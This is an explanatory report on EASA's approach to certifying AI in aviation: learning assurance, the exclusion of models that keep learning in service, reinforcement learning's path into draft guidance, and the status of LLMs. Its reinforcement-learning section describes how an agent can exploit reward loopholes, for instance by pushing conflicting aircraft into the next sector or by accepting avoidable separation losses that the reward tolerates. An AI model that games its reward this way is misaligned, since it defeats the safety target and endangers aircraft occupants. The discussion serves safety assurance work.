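# EASA's position on continual learning, reinforcement learning and generative AI

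## What does EASA approve, and which of its documents set the limits for AI?

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies civil aircraft and aviation equipment, approves the organisations that design and maintain them, and drafts the rules that both must follow. Its powers come from the Basic Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, which also covers air traffic management, aerodromes, drones and crew training. EASA set up a task force on artificial intelligence (AI) in October 2018 and has since been working out how to approve products that contain AI. It began with models that developers train, test and then freeze. It left out models that keep learning in service, and it deferred reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and generative AI to later guidance.

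### Certification and trained models

A company that wants a certificate has to show, before the product enters service, that a defined design performs its intended function safely. Testing alone cannot show this for complex software, because nobody can run every combination of inputs. Aviation authorities therefore also examine how the engineers built it, which is called development assurance. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) defines development assurance as the planned and systematic actions that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation. Engineers write down what the system must do, divide that into requirements for each part, write code to meet them and test the code against them. An inspector can then trace a piece of code back to the requirement it meets. Applicants must provide more of this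 evidence when a failure would have worse consequences.

A neural network interrupts that chain. If a camera system helps a pilot find the runway, engineers can require it to detect the runway from a given distance, but they don't write a requirement for each of the network's weights, the numbers used to compute an answer from the pixels. Training on example images sets those numbers. EASA wrote in Roadmap 2.0 that the behaviour is contained in the data sets, which makes it harder to keep a link to the higher-level requirements, and that good data management has to replace that link.

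EASA also distinguishes unpredictability from randomness. A network with fixed weights is deterministic because it always gives the same output for the same input. But its output for an image unlike any in its training data may still be very hard to predict.

EASA still considers development assurance sound for the system as a whole and for putting a finished model onto hardware. For the layer in between, it created learning assurance, which it set out in full in *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, the second issue of its Concept Paper on AI. Learning assurance is the process for showing, through evidence about data, training and testing, that a trained model is fit for its purpose. Its definition closely follows that of development assurance, but refers to errors in the learning process instead of errors in requirements and design. It also requires the applicant to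 demonstrate that the model generalises, which means it performs adequately on operational data it never saw in training, and that it is robust, which means it maintains its performance in all foreseeable conditions.

Much of the evidence concerns whether the training data are correct, complete and representative. Completeness is judged against the operational design domain (ODD), the declared set of conditions in which the AI component is meant to work. For the runway camera, the ODD might give ranges for distance, approach angle, light and rain, and the permitted range of one could depend on the value of another. Aviation engineers already record operating conditions for whole systems, and EASA calls the formal version of that record the operational domain. It added the ODD because choosing training data requires finer detail. After approval, the ODD also serves as the reference for monitoring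 the model's input data in operation. If the ODD omits a condition, neither the training set nor the monitoring will cover it.

EASA did not think this method ready for the most critical functions. Assurance levels for airborne equipment start at A, the most demanding. In Issue 02, EASA said it would at first accept supervised learning only in AI components with no items at level A or B, and unsupervised learning only at level D. It explained that some means of showing compliance did not exist yet, and that those for unsupervised learning were even less mature, particularly for putting bounds on how well a model generalises.

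### Three questions about a model

Discussion of EASA's limits often runs together three questions: how developers trained a model, whether it still changes in service, and what it produces.

There are three main kinds of training. In supervised learning, the algorithm adjusts the model to reduce the difference between its outputs and the labels on a data set. In unsupervised learning, the algorithm looks for a stable solution in data without labels. In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent practises in an environment, and the algorithm updates the model according to rewards and penalties for the effects of the agent's actions.

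Offline learning finishes before approval and leaves the model frozen, meaning its parameters no longer change. Online learning keeps changing the model while it is in operational use. EASA also calls online learning adaptive learning, and AI researchers often call it continual learning.

As for output, a model may produce a classification, a number, an action or generated text.

Whether a model keeps learning in operation is largely independent of how it was trained and what it produces. A developer can train a collision-avoidance agent by RL in a simulator, then fix its parameters before installing it, which makes it a frozen model. A large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on large amounts of text to generate text, is also frozen if its supplier ships it with fixed parameters, even if its wording varies from one run to the next. A supervised image classifier becomes an online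 learner if its operator lets it update itself after each flight. Excluding online learning therefore does not by itself exclude RL or LLMs.

EASA also set the limits on RL and online learning separately. Issue 02 covers supervised and unsupervised learning but not RL, and in a different item it covers frozen models but not online learning. LLMs fell outside Issue 02 because it dealt only with machine learning, and EASA classed them as hybrid AI, its term for systems that combine machine learning with other approaches, such as logic- and knowledge-based AI, which draws inferences from explicit rules.

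EASA has a further scale for how much authority the system has:

- At Level 1, assistance to a human, the system supports the user, who takes every decision and carries out every action.
- At Level 2, human-AI teaming, the system can select and carry out actions itself while the user oversees it and can override it at any time.
- At Level 3, advanced automation, the system has full authority to decide and act, with a human monitoring remotely or with no human involved.

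Issue 02 covers AI only up to Level 2, so a frozen, supervised model with Level 3 authority was outside its scope. An RL agent was also outside its scope, even if it only gave advice.

### The documents and their legal weight

EASA's position is spread over three kinds of document. A Roadmap is a plan of work and creates no duties. A Concept Paper is technical guidance that lists objectives and suggests ways to meet them. Issue 01 was *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications*. EASA cautioned in both Issue 01 and Issue 02 that the text was not definitive or detailed guidance and did not guarantee approval. In June 2026, EASA opened a draft of Issue 03 for comment and described it as the last Concept Paper foreseen under Roadmap 2.0 (EASA, 2026). A Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) is draft regulatory material that EASA publishes for consultation. In the first on AI,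 NPA 2025-07, EASA proposes detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, known as DS.AI.

| Document | Date | Status | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadmap 1.0 | February 2020 | Plan | Machine learning, including deep learning |
| Concept Paper Issue 01 | December 2021 | Non-binding guidance | Machine learning at Level 1 |
| Roadmap 2.0 | May 2023 | Plan | Adds logic- and knowledge-based, statistical and hybrid AI; names RL |
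| Concept Paper Issue 02 | March 2024 | Non-binding guidance | Supervised and unsupervised learning, frozen models, Levels 1 and 2 |
| NPA 2025-07 | 10 November 2025 | Proposed specifications | Supervised and unsupervised learning, Levels 1 and 2 |
| Concept Paper Proposed Issue 03 | 3 June 2026 | Draft guidance, comments to 12 August 2026 | Adds RL, logic- and knowledge-based AI and Level 3 |

The Concept Papers are non-binding, but EASA can apply their content to a particular certification project, for instance through a Certification Review Item, the document in which it settles an open point with the applicant. EASA says it was already applying the first two Concept Papers to projects in 2023 through special conditions, which are extra requirements for designs that the existing rules do not foresee. It had published the first special condition on machine learning in April 2022, and Level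 1 applications in general aviation were then going through certification. The guidance therefore had practical force for those applicants long before any general rule existed.

EASA's Roadmap can include a technique that its guidance and proposed rule don't cover, as it did with RL in November 2025. Roadmap 2.0 names RL as part of machine learning and mentions research groups investigating it for detecting and resolving conflicts between aircraft. In Issue 02 of the guidance, EASA deferred RL to the next update. The proposed rule, NPA 2025-07, then covered only supervised and unsupervised learning, with RL, knowledge-based, hybrid and generative AI to follow later, as Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported. In June 2026 EASA added RL to the draft guidance but left the proposed rule unchanged.

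EASA planned to develop guidance and rules at different speeds. Waller's November 2025 presentation, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, showed Issue 03 and the rulemaking running side by side in a "consolidation phase" from 2024 to 2027, with Issue 03 extending the technical scope while the rulemaking turned older guidance into rules. A topic's appearance in the Roadmap is therefore weak evidence that a rule is coming. Roadmap 2.0 also includes online learning, but as a problem that calls for a strong limitation.

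### Rulemaking task RMT.0742 and the AI Act

The rules come out of a project that EASA calls RMT.0742. Its terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, make Issue 02 the basis for the work, which explains why the proposed rule shares that document's limits. They divide the task into four parts:

1. a general framework for AI trustworthiness in aviation;
2. generic guidance and acceptable means of compliance, meaning ways of meeting a requirement that EASA accepts in advance;
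3. changes to the rules of the aviation domains that Article 108 of the EU AI Act identifies;
4. changes for other domains, such as aerodromes.

The list of regulations and regulatory frameworks that EASA expects to amend has seventeen entries, from initial airworthiness to ground handling.

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies to aircraft indirectly, through Article 108, its requirements for high-risk AI systems. These requirements are in Chapter III, Section 2, and include risk management, data governance, transparency and human oversight. Article 108 amends the Basic Regulation, as EASA (2026) explained in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. The European Commission must take the requirements into account when it adopts new aviation acts on airworthiness, air traffic management or unmanned aircraft that concern AI safety components. EASA's job under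 RMT.0742 is to turn the requirements into something an aviation engineer can comply with and an inspector can check.

In Roadmap 2.0, EASA originally expected a "Part-AI" at the level of EU regulation, with requirements for authorities, organisations and trustworthiness. The proposed DS.AI is instead a set of detailed specifications, which EASA issues by its own decision and which rank below regulations. Even a final DS.AI would therefore need domain rules that refer to it before it could govern, for example, the approval of a cockpit system. This makes the third part of the task more important than its place in the list suggests.

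### Where the work stood in December 2026

DS.AI was still a proposal as of the latest report. The consultation was originally to last three months, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), but EASA's consultation list gives a closing date of 10 March 2026, a month later. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA's rulemaking system listed the proposal as awaiting responses to comments.

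EASA had planned a second NPA for 2026 to apply the general framework to individual domains, but it had not opened one by 2 December. The proposals with 2026 numbers on its rulemaking list concern aerodromes, environmental standards and large aeroplanes, and none belongs to RMT.0742. EASA could still publish the second NPA in the last weeks of the year, but this looks unlikely because it has not yet answered the comments on the first.

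Issue 03 was also unfinished when EASA last described it, in its September conference paper, which still listed it as a proposed issue a month after comments closed. Under the Roadmap 2.0 timetable, consultation on Level 3 guidance was due in 2025 and final guidance for Levels 1 and 2 in 2026, so the programme is running somewhat late.

Meanwhile, the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), has amended both the AI Act and the Basic Regulation. It entered into force on 27 July 2026. Lewis Silkin's law firm note *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) treats the postponement of the obligations for high-risk systems as the most consequential change. The postponement probably matters little for aviation, because those obligations reach aircraft only through aviation rules that do not exist yet. A provision on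 testing may matter more. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal (2025), on which the final law was based, would extend real-world testing to high-risk AI in products that have their own sector legislation, including aircraft. None of this appears to have changed the direction of RMT.0742. Six weeks after the Omnibus took effect, EASA's rulemaking manager for AI was due to give an update on the task in Cologne, and AVweb described the same plan as before, with a general framework first and the individual domains later.

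## Why does EASA exclude models that keep learning in service?

EASA excludes online learning because it is very hard to provide assurance for software that keeps changing. That reason has barely changed since 2020, but EASA's conclusion has become firmer, and the exclusion has moved from a remark in a plan to a clause in a proposed rule.

### How the exclusion hardened

In Roadmap 1.0, EASA (2020) called a system adaptive if it continues to learn in real-time operation. EASA judged such learning "incompatible with current certification processes" and expected that allowing it would require large changes to regulations and guidance. But it concluded only that the issue "may require to be bounded", and it listed adaptivity as a subject for learning assurance, alongside data quality and verification. At that point, EASA seems to have expected to write guidance on adaptivity.

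In Issue 01 of its guidance, EASA covered only offline learning, with the model "'frozen' at the time of approval", and expressly excluded "adaptive or online learning processes". In Roadmap 2.0, EASA repeated the 2020 explanation almost word for word, but now wrote that the problem required "a strong limitation for safety-related systems". That limitation does not cover systems unrelated to safety, such as a program that sorts job applications. EASA also listed adaptive learning among the challenges on which future Concept Papers would need to give guidance.

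Issue 02 gave no reason for the exclusion. EASA kept the scope sentence from Issue 01 and dropped only the word "adaptive", which probably changes nothing, since Roadmap 2.0 had already equated adaptive with online learning. Issue 02 also uses adaptivity in another sense, listing it among the capabilities an AI system needs to work in a team with a human, where tasks may pass between them during a flight. A model with frozen parameters can do this, for example by managing the throttles during the climb and later leaving them to the pilot. EASA excludes changes to the model itself, but the model's behaviour may still vary with the situation.

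Issue 02 also treats online learning differently from the other topics it leaves out. EASA wrote that it was "not covering yet" Level 3 and promised to address RL in the next update, but it made no such promise about online learning.

The proposed rule appears to keep the exclusion. DS.AI.010 is the clause that sets the scope of the proposed specifications. According to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary on a website for drone pilots, it admits Level 1 and Level 2 systems but excludes:

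- systems whose failure could be catastrophic;
- online learning systems;
- hybrid AI with a high safety impact, which matters for LLMs;
- AI verification tools without independent human checks.

This summary paraphrases the clause and may omit some of its conditions. The entry on online learning is still unsurprising, because EASA based the rulemaking on Issue 02.

Online learning is the only entry with no condition about how severe a failure would be or who checks the results. Read literally, the clause would exclude an assistant that only suggests radio frequencies to a pilot if it learned in flight, however harmless its mistakes. EASA has been more flexible about tools. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA explained that a tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. The same reasoning could allow a learning tool on the ground if a person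 checks every result, although EASA has not proposed this.

Proposed Issue 03 does not seem to change this exclusion. EASA (2026) said that it would complete the technical scope of Roadmap 2.0, but did not name online learning among the additions. Online learning is also not among the techniques that EASA plans to add to the proposed rule later. The next natural time to consider it would be the last phase of the Roadmap, from 2029, when EASA intends to adapt its framework to further innovation in AI.

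### Why an update breaks the evidence

EASA has never spelled out its argument in more than a few sentences, but the steps follow from the way certification works.

An approval covers a particular configuration of hardware and software, which the applicant declares. Configuration control ensures that the installed product matches the approved one. For a neural network, the configuration has to include the weights, because two networks with the same code but different weights can behave differently.

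The test evidence is also specific to that configuration. Learning assurance requires engineers to verify the trained model and then the inference model, which is the version converted to run on the aircraft's hardware. EASA lists this conversion among its main challenges, because optimising a model for its hardware must not alter what the model computes.

A model that updates itself in service bypasses both checks. It also learns from data that nobody has examined, which may be the more serious gap because learning assurance depends so heavily on checked data. An aircraft that spent the winter flying to three Alpine airports would train its model almost entirely on snowy conditions. A supervised model also needs correct labels, which something on board would have to provide. EASA named data poisoning, the corruption of training data by an attacker, as a new kind of vulnerability in AI systems.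 If a model trains on whatever its sensors receive, an attacker can influence its training through those sensors.

Online learning would also soon give each aircraft in a fleet a different model, even if they all left the factory with the same one. A fault that investigators found in one aircraft might then be absent from the others or take a different form in them.

The same obstacle exists in air traffic management. EASA noted in Issue 02 that a provider must handle any change to hardware, software, procedures or personnel through a change management process, and must obtain the authority's approval for the complete change. Providers of air traffic services must also assess the safety of the change. Other providers, such as those that supply communications or navigation signals, must show that the service will behave as specified and continue to do so. It is hard to see how a provider could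 show this for a system that keeps learning from new traffic.

### An illustration with numbers

Consider a made-up example. A runway-detection model fails on each independent test with an unknown probability p, and engineers run n tests without seeing a failure. The probability of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05:

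(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

A bound of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 tests without a failure.

Suppose fifty aircraft carry the model, each lands four times a day, and each copy updates itself after every landing. The fleet would produce 200 new models a day. Giving each the same statistical evidence as the original would take six million tests a day.

An obvious reply is that an updated model is nearly the same as its predecessor, so it shouldn't have to start from nothing. That is partly right. The new model can fail where the old one succeeded only if the two give different outputs, so

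new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + share of inputs on which the outputs differ.

Engineers can estimate the share of images on which the two models' outputs differ with little effort, by running both on recorded images without knowing the right answers. But if the outputs differ on even 1% of images, the guaranteed bound on the error rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100. The new model may be better than the old one, but the old tests can't show it. Old evidence carries over best to the least useful updates, those that change almost nothing.

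Tests alone could not justify even a frozen model at the strictest targets. 120magl reports that in the proposed specifications, "extremely improbable" means less than once in a billion operational hours. By the same arithmetic, showing this by testing would take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 300,000 years for a single unit. The case for a frozen model therefore also depends on evidence about its development, and a self-updating model loses that evidence as well.

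### Improving a model on the ground

EASA does let developers improve a model after approval, as long as the learning happens offline. The operator monitors the system in service and records data. Engineers select and label the useful data, retrain the model, verify the result and submit the new version for approval as a change to the product. The fleet flies with the old version until the new one is approved.

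Several of EASA's requirements support this route. In Issue 02, EASA asks for data recording to monitor the system's safety continuously and help investigators after an accident. In Roadmap 2.0, EASA acknowledges that this continuous safety management goes beyond existing requirements for products in operation and may trigger retraining.

It is unclear how quickly a new version can reach the fleet, because that depends largely on whether the retrained model counts as a minor or a major change. Under EU airworthiness rules, a design organisation with the right approval can approve minor changes itself, while major changes normally go to EASA. It is also unclear how much work the developer has to repeat. EASA raised this question in 2020, when it listed retraining part of a network, rather than repeating the full learning process, as a subject for learning assurance. Retraining only a few layers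 saves computing time, but it can still change the output for any image, so it saves little testing.

Gathering fresh test data also takes time. The fleet in the example makes 200 landings a day, so it would need 150 days to record 30,000 new ones. Engineers could reuse the original test set, but if they keep adjusting a model until it passes the same 30,000 tests, those tests are no longer independent evidence. Proposed Issue 03 may help. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal blog's account of the proposal's opening chapters, describes "shadow operations", in which a system runs to gather real-world data that can count as service experience. A developer might use them to try a retrained model on real flights while the approved version remains in use.

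### What freezing does not solve

The 3/n bound holds only for the model that was tested, under the conditions of the test. Online learning changes the model, so the bound no longer applies. Freezing the model prevents this, but conditions can still change as airports install new lighting, camera lenses age and traffic patterns shift. A frozen model can then become less safe, and the old tests no longer describe the system's performance.

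EASA's answer is to monitor models in service. In its September paper, EASA suggested that authorities ask applicants how they detect and manage performance degradation, data drift and unexpected behaviour after deployment. A monitor can flag inputs outside the conditions declared in the operational design domain (ODD), such as heavier rain than the model was built for. It can also detect falling accuracy when the right answer becomes known later. For the runway camera, after each landing, engineers can compare the model's estimate with the aircraft's recorded position.

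Changes that the ODD does not describe are harder to catch. If an airport replaces its approach lights with LEDs, the images may look different even though distance, angle, light and rain all stay within their declared ranges. An increase in rare failures is also hard to detect. If the model's failure rate rose from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,000, the example fleet would see a failure about every ten days instead of every fifty. It could take a month or more to distinguish that from bad luck, and the aircraft would keep flying in the meantime. Monitoring also does not determine what should happen after a problem is found and before a new version is approved. The operator can switch the function off or restrict its use, but that reduces safety if crews have come to depend on it.

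Online learning would not fix most of this. A model can't learn much from failures it almost never meets, and it would also need a source of correct answers. Online learning is best suited to estimating a quantity that drifts slowly, differs between aircraft and is easy to check. Sensor calibration and fuel quantity estimation, both of which EASA mentioned as possible uses of machine learning, may come close. An unconditional exclusion gives up the most benefit in such cases, but even there, engineers can often keep the network frozen and handle the drift with an ordinary calibration value that has fixed limits. The exclusion therefore looks well founded for anything critical, but it is harder to defend for low-risk functions, where a wrong update would do little harm and someone would notice it quickly.

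### The AI Act and the FAA

Unlike EASA, the EU AI Act provides for high-risk systems that continue to learn after they reach the market. Article 15(4) requires developers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the inputs for later operations. Such a loop could arise in air traffic control. EASA described a Singaporean prototype that learned from recordings of how controllers resolve conflicts between aircraft, and then proposed its own resolutions. If such a tool kept learning in service, controllers would accept some of its suggestions, those decisions would enter its training data, and further training would gradually reinforce its earlier suggestions.

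Article 15 of the AI Act is in Chapter III, Section 2, so new aviation acts on AI safety components must take it into account. This does not oblige EASA to admit online learning, because a law can regulate how developers build such systems even if the rules for one sector accept none of them. But it does mean that EASA can't attribute the exclusion to the AI Act, so the reason has to come from aviation's own standard of proof.

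Article 43(4) of the Act also lets a provider describe, at the first conformity assessment, how a learning system and its performance will change. Changes within that description do not count as a substantial modification, which would require a new assessment. Article 108 does not apply this mechanism to aviation, because Article 43 is outside Section 2, but EASA could devise something similar to allow learning in service. This would fit the remark in Roadmap 1.0 that online learning might need to be bounded. The applicant would then have to show that every model the learning process could produce is safe, instead of testing one. That is feasible for a single calibration value with hard limits but far harder for a network with millions of weights.

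The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes the same distinction as EASA. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates "learned" AI, which developers train beforehand and then keep static, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in operation. The FAA treats the two as separate assurance problems and favours an incremental approach. Its document is a plan, like EASA's Roadmaps, and offers no method for approving a learning system. Neither agency has a ready route for a manufacturer that wants to certify one.

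## How did reinforcement learning move from deferral to draft guidance?

EASA defined reinforcement learning (RL) in the 2021 draft of its first AI guidance, but did not add it to the guidance until a June 2026 draft. The proposed rule still leaves it out. EASA gave no reason for excluding RL when it set the scope of Issue 02. The likely reason is that learning assurance depends on checked data sets, while an RL agent learns its behaviour from a reward and, usually, a simulator.

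### How an agent learns

In its 2021 draft, EASA loosely described reinforcement learning as reinforcing a neural network for positive results and punishing it for negative ones. In Issue 02, EASA added the environment where the agent practises and the effects of its actions. Most of the difficulty in certifying reinforcement learning comes from these two elements.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes an agent from Project Bluebird, a British collaboration between industry and universities. It directs simulated aircraft through en route airspace, where they cruise between airports. Training repeats the same few steps:

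1. The simulator supplies a state, which is the information the agent acts on. Here it consists of the bearings and distances between aircraft, their vertical separation, their deviation from the route and the time since the last instruction.
2. The agent chooses an action using its policy, the rule that links states to actions. It can turn an aircraft left or right, make it climb or descend, or combine these.
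3. The simulator moves the traffic forward and produces the next state.
4. A reward function scores the result. This one favours staying near the centre of the route and keeping aircraft apart, and it discourages excessive or oscillating instructions.
5. The algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions leading to higher scores become more likely. It does so in small steps, because a large change could ruin a policy that worked.

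The algorithm is usually designed to increase a discounted total, G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where each r is a reward and γ is a number slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. The developer chooses both γ and the reward function.

After training, the developer can freeze the policy, as EASA's exclusion of learning in service would require. That exclusion is particularly easy to defend for RL because an agent learns partly by trying actions whose effects it can't yet predict, which is harmless in a simulator but could cause harm in real traffic.

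### Why guidance for supervised learning does not carry over

For a runway-detection camera, engineers can collect images, label them, check that they cover the operational design domain (ODD) and set some aside for testing. An RL agent instead generates its own training data, and its actions determine which situations it encounters. If an agent learns early in training to separate aircraft by turning them long before they meet, it will rarely encounter two aircraft head-on at ten miles and will get little practice at resolving that situation. In service, a controller might give it exactly that situation to resolve. Engineers therefore have to start some training runs from positions that the agent would normally avoid, and show that the full set of starting positions covers the ODD.

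Conflict resolution also has no labels, because several instructions may solve the same conflict and the best one may depend on traffic that arrives ten minutes later. Engineers have to run whole traffic scenarios instead of just counting how often the agent gives the right answer. They measure outcomes such as how often aircraft come too close, how many extra miles they fly and how many instructions pilots receive.

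Mistakes also carry forward, because a wrong turn changes the traffic that follows, whereas a camera's error on one image doesn't alter the next image. If an agent gives 50 instructions an hour and each independently has a 1% chance of error, the chance of at least one error in an hour is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. In practice the errors would not be independent, because one bad turn can create the next conflict.

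EASA's general advice still fits supervised learning better than RL. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA suggested that authorities ask applicants how they selected, labelled and protected their data sets, and whether the data are representative. An RL developer could answer for the data behind the simulator, but the agent's training involves no labelled data set. EASA also suggested asking how applicants verify generalisation and robustness, and that question applies to RL unchanged.

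### The reward as a safety requirement

A safety requirement for a conflict-resolution agent would limit how often aircraft come closer than the permitted minimum separation, which in en route airspace is typically 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. The training algorithm uses the numbers in the reward function rather than using this requirement directly, and those numbers determine how much safety the agent will give up for other goals, even if nobody intended them to.

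As an illustration, take a made-up agent that loses 1 point for a detour and 1,000 points for a loss of separation. Let p be the probability of losing separation if the aircraft fly on, and q the probability after a detour. Flying on has the lower expected cost when

1,000p < 1 + 1,000q, so p − q < 1/1,000.

The agent therefore flies on whenever the detour would lower the risk by less than 1 in 1,000. Suppose it handles 500 encounters a day in which a detour would remove a risk of 1 in 2,000. It will fly on in all of them, causing on average one avoidable loss of separation every four days. This is the best policy for the reward it was given, so the agent has not malfunctioned. If the safety target allows one loss of separation in a million encounters, the penalty is about a thousand times too small.

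The discount makes this worse. If the agent decides every ten seconds and the loss of separation would occur ten minutes later, the penalty is discounted over 60 decisions. With γ = 0.99, it shrinks to 1,000 × 0.99⁶⁰, or about 547 points, and the agent accepts a risk of 1 in 547. With γ = 0.95, it shrinks to about 46 points, and the agent accepts a risk of 1 in 46. Engineers often choose γ to make training fast and stable, but lowering it from 0.99 to 0.95 here raises the accepted risk more than tenfold.

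Raising the penalty to a million points would correct the trade-off but make training harder. If separation fails once in a million encounters, the average penalty is 1 point per encounter, with a standard deviation of about 1,000. Estimating that average to within a standard error of 0.1 takes 100 million simulated encounters. With a penalty of 1,000 and a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, it takes 100,000. Engineers can save time by simulating dangerous encounters more often than they occur, but they must then adjust the estimate to reflect the real frequency.

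An alternative is to put a conventional conflict check between the agent and the aircraft. The check would block any instruction that it predicts will breach the separation minimum, and engineers could assure it with existing methods. But blocking instructions would not help if the agent gives none while two aircraft converge, so the check would also need to be able to issue its own instructions, or at least alert a controller in time.

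A reward can also have loopholes. If an agent loses points only for conflicts inside its own sector, it can improve its score by steering both aircraft into the next sector before the conflict occurs. The Bluebird agent's reward for staying on route should discourage this. Validating the reward is therefore a safety task. Engineers need to work out which risks the reward makes worth taking, compare them with the safety target and search for other behaviour that scores well but that no controller would accept.

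### How far a simulator can be trusted

RL has one advantage for testing because a simulator can produce encounters on demand. By the 3/n rule, three million independent encounters without a failure would put the failure rate below 1 in a million with 95% confidence. A fleet would take decades to collect that many landings.

The bound applies only to the simulator's traffic, however. For real traffic, roughly,

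real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + share of real encounters that the simulator gets wrong.

If one real encounter in 10,000 involves something missing from the simulator, such as a pilot who mishears an instruction, the guarantee is no better than about 1 in 10,000, no matter how many simulations are run.

The Bluebird simulator predicts a range of possible trajectories for each aircraft. Its developers drew on operational data from more than 20 million flights handled by NATS, the main British air traffic control provider. That is a strong basis for simulating ordinary traffic, and even something that happens on one flight in a million should appear about 20 times. But human controllers directed all of these flights, so the data contain little evidence of how crews and aircraft would respond to instructions that controllers seldom give. The simulator is therefore least reliable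 where the agent departs furthest from human practice.

Errors in the simulator also multiply errors in the reward. If the simulator understates every risk tenfold, the agent in the example will fly on even when the detour would lower the actual risk by almost 1 in 100.

The choice of state also matters. The inputs listed for the Bluebird agent do not include weather. An agent with only those inputs could resolve a conflict by turning an aircraft towards a thunderstorm, unless the ODD excluded storms or a controller handled them.

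### EASA's path to draft guidance

EASA has added one type of learning with each issue of its guidance. Issue 01 covered supervised learning, and Issue 02 introduced "an initial set of objectives" for unsupervised learning. EASA wrote in Issue 02 that reinforcement learning (RL) "will be further addressed in a next update of this Concept Paper". Issue 02 limits how critical a supervised or unsupervised component may be, but sets no such limit for RL components because it offers them no route to approval.

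RL had by then been in EASA's plans for almost a year. The research on conflict resolution that EASA mentioned in Roadmap 2.0 involved SESAR 3, the EU's air traffic management research programme, along with companies and air navigation service providers. EASA reported a forecast that "virtual co-controllers" would be resolving conflicts around 2035, and stressed that this was an industry prediction, not a target. Because the main application was so far off, EASA had time to deal with camera systems and pilot assistants first.

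The rule proposed in November 2025 left RL for a later extension, for which Unmanned Airspace reported no date. Proposed Issue 03 of the draft guidance adds both RL and Level 3, and EASA called the document a "vector of exploration" for the aviation community. Adding them together makes sense for conflict resolution, since an agent trained to choose actions could eventually carry them out, but an RL agent might equally remain an adviser at Level 1.

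EASA has publicly described the draft's scope in more detail than the evidence an RL developer would need. mefby's account of the opening chapters suggests that learning assurance keeps its tests for training data and also applies them to scenarios, as EASA had already indicated in Issue 02. For an RL agent, the scenarios are presumably the traffic situations it trains in, which are its closest equivalent to a data set.

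Checking them would address coverage but would not show that the reward matches the safety requirement. Neither the June announcement nor the September conference paper explains how EASA would judge a reward function, or how critical an RL component is allowed to be. A strict limit on criticality seems likely at first, as with unsupervised learning, because the means of compliance for RL are probably even less mature.

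EASA also has less research of its own to build on. Its Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) project studied generalisation, data completeness and representativeness, and robustness. These topics matter for RL, but they do not include reward design or simulator fidelity.

mefby describes another idea in the draft that could affect conflict resolution. Under "net safety benefit", a system that demonstrably makes operations safer could qualify for an assurance level one step lower than it would otherwise need, though never where a failure would be catastrophic. An agent that prevented more losses of separation than it caused would be an obvious candidate. But if the evidence of benefit came from the simulator in which the agent trained, a flaw in that simulator could both hide the agent's failures and earn it lighter scrutiny.

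### Research on assuring RL

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS, an existing method for building a structured argument that a machine-learning component is safe, to reinforcement learning. The resulting iterative process, AMLAS-RL, offers a way to organise the evidence. The paper's running example is a wheeled vehicle that must reach a target without colliding with anything.

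The vehicle faces a simple version of the controller's problem, because it also has to make progress without hitting anything, and its developers must decide how heavily to penalize a collision. Unlike an airliner, though, it can stop when in doubt. An en route sector also contains many aircraft, each with a crew that may respond late or refuse an instruction. The method could give an aviation developer a structure for arguing that the reward and training scenarios are adequate, but the developer would still have to supply evidence from air traffic.

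The Bluebird work is more directly relevant to the simulator problem because it uses operational data. Its reward also has three parts, covering route-keeping, separation and a penalty for frequent instructions, which makes the trade-offs easier to inspect. An engineer could calculate how much each part contributed to a decision and show a controller the result.

Trials with people can show whether controllers understand an assistant's suggestions and notice the bad ones, whatever technique the assistant uses. Unmanned Airspace's *SESAR JU JARVIS tests AI for conflict resolution with new airspace entrants* describes one such trial from the SESAR project JARVIS, in which the French civil aviation university ENAC and Airbus Defence and Space tested a digital assistant that helps controllers resolve conflicts. An RL tool at Level 1 or 2 would need the same kind of evidence, because its safety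 case would rely partly on the controller.

EASA is still gathering material on RL. It invited industry to present recent RL developments at its AI Days conference in Cologne in September 2026, and AVweb reported a session on RL research on the second day. The conference paper from the same month still groups RL with "emerging technologies".

The "shadow operations" in Proposed Issue 03 could supply some of the missing evidence, but they would work better for a runway camera than for an RL agent. Engineers can check the camera's estimates after landing. But an agent's instruction is meant to change the traffic, and when the human controller gives a different one, the aircraft follow that instead, so nobody can observe what the agent's instruction would have led to.

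## Where do large language models and generative AI stand?

EASA has not yet proposed a rule under which an applicant could certify a large language model (LLM). Its 2026 draft guidance appears to allow LLMs, but only where a failure would do little harm. Companies have more freedom with tools used on the ground, where the main question is whether someone checks the output.

### From a definition to draft guidance

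In Roadmap 2.0, EASA adopted the definition of AI from the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act, which lists "content" among the things an AI system can generate. According to a note in the document, part of one chapter was written with ChatGPT, and human readers then corrected it. EASA set no requirements for such models. The language application it described was the narrower task of converting radio calls between pilots and controllers into text.

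Roadmap 2.0 gave neuro-symbolic reasoning, which combines neural networks with explicit logic, as its example of hybrid AI. In November 2025, Waller's slides added LLMs as another example. The label is odd for an LLM on its own, which is a neural network with no explicit rules or knowledge base. It better suits a system built around an LLM, such as the framework in *Building Trust in the Skies* (2026), which grounds the LLM's answers in structured aviation knowledge.

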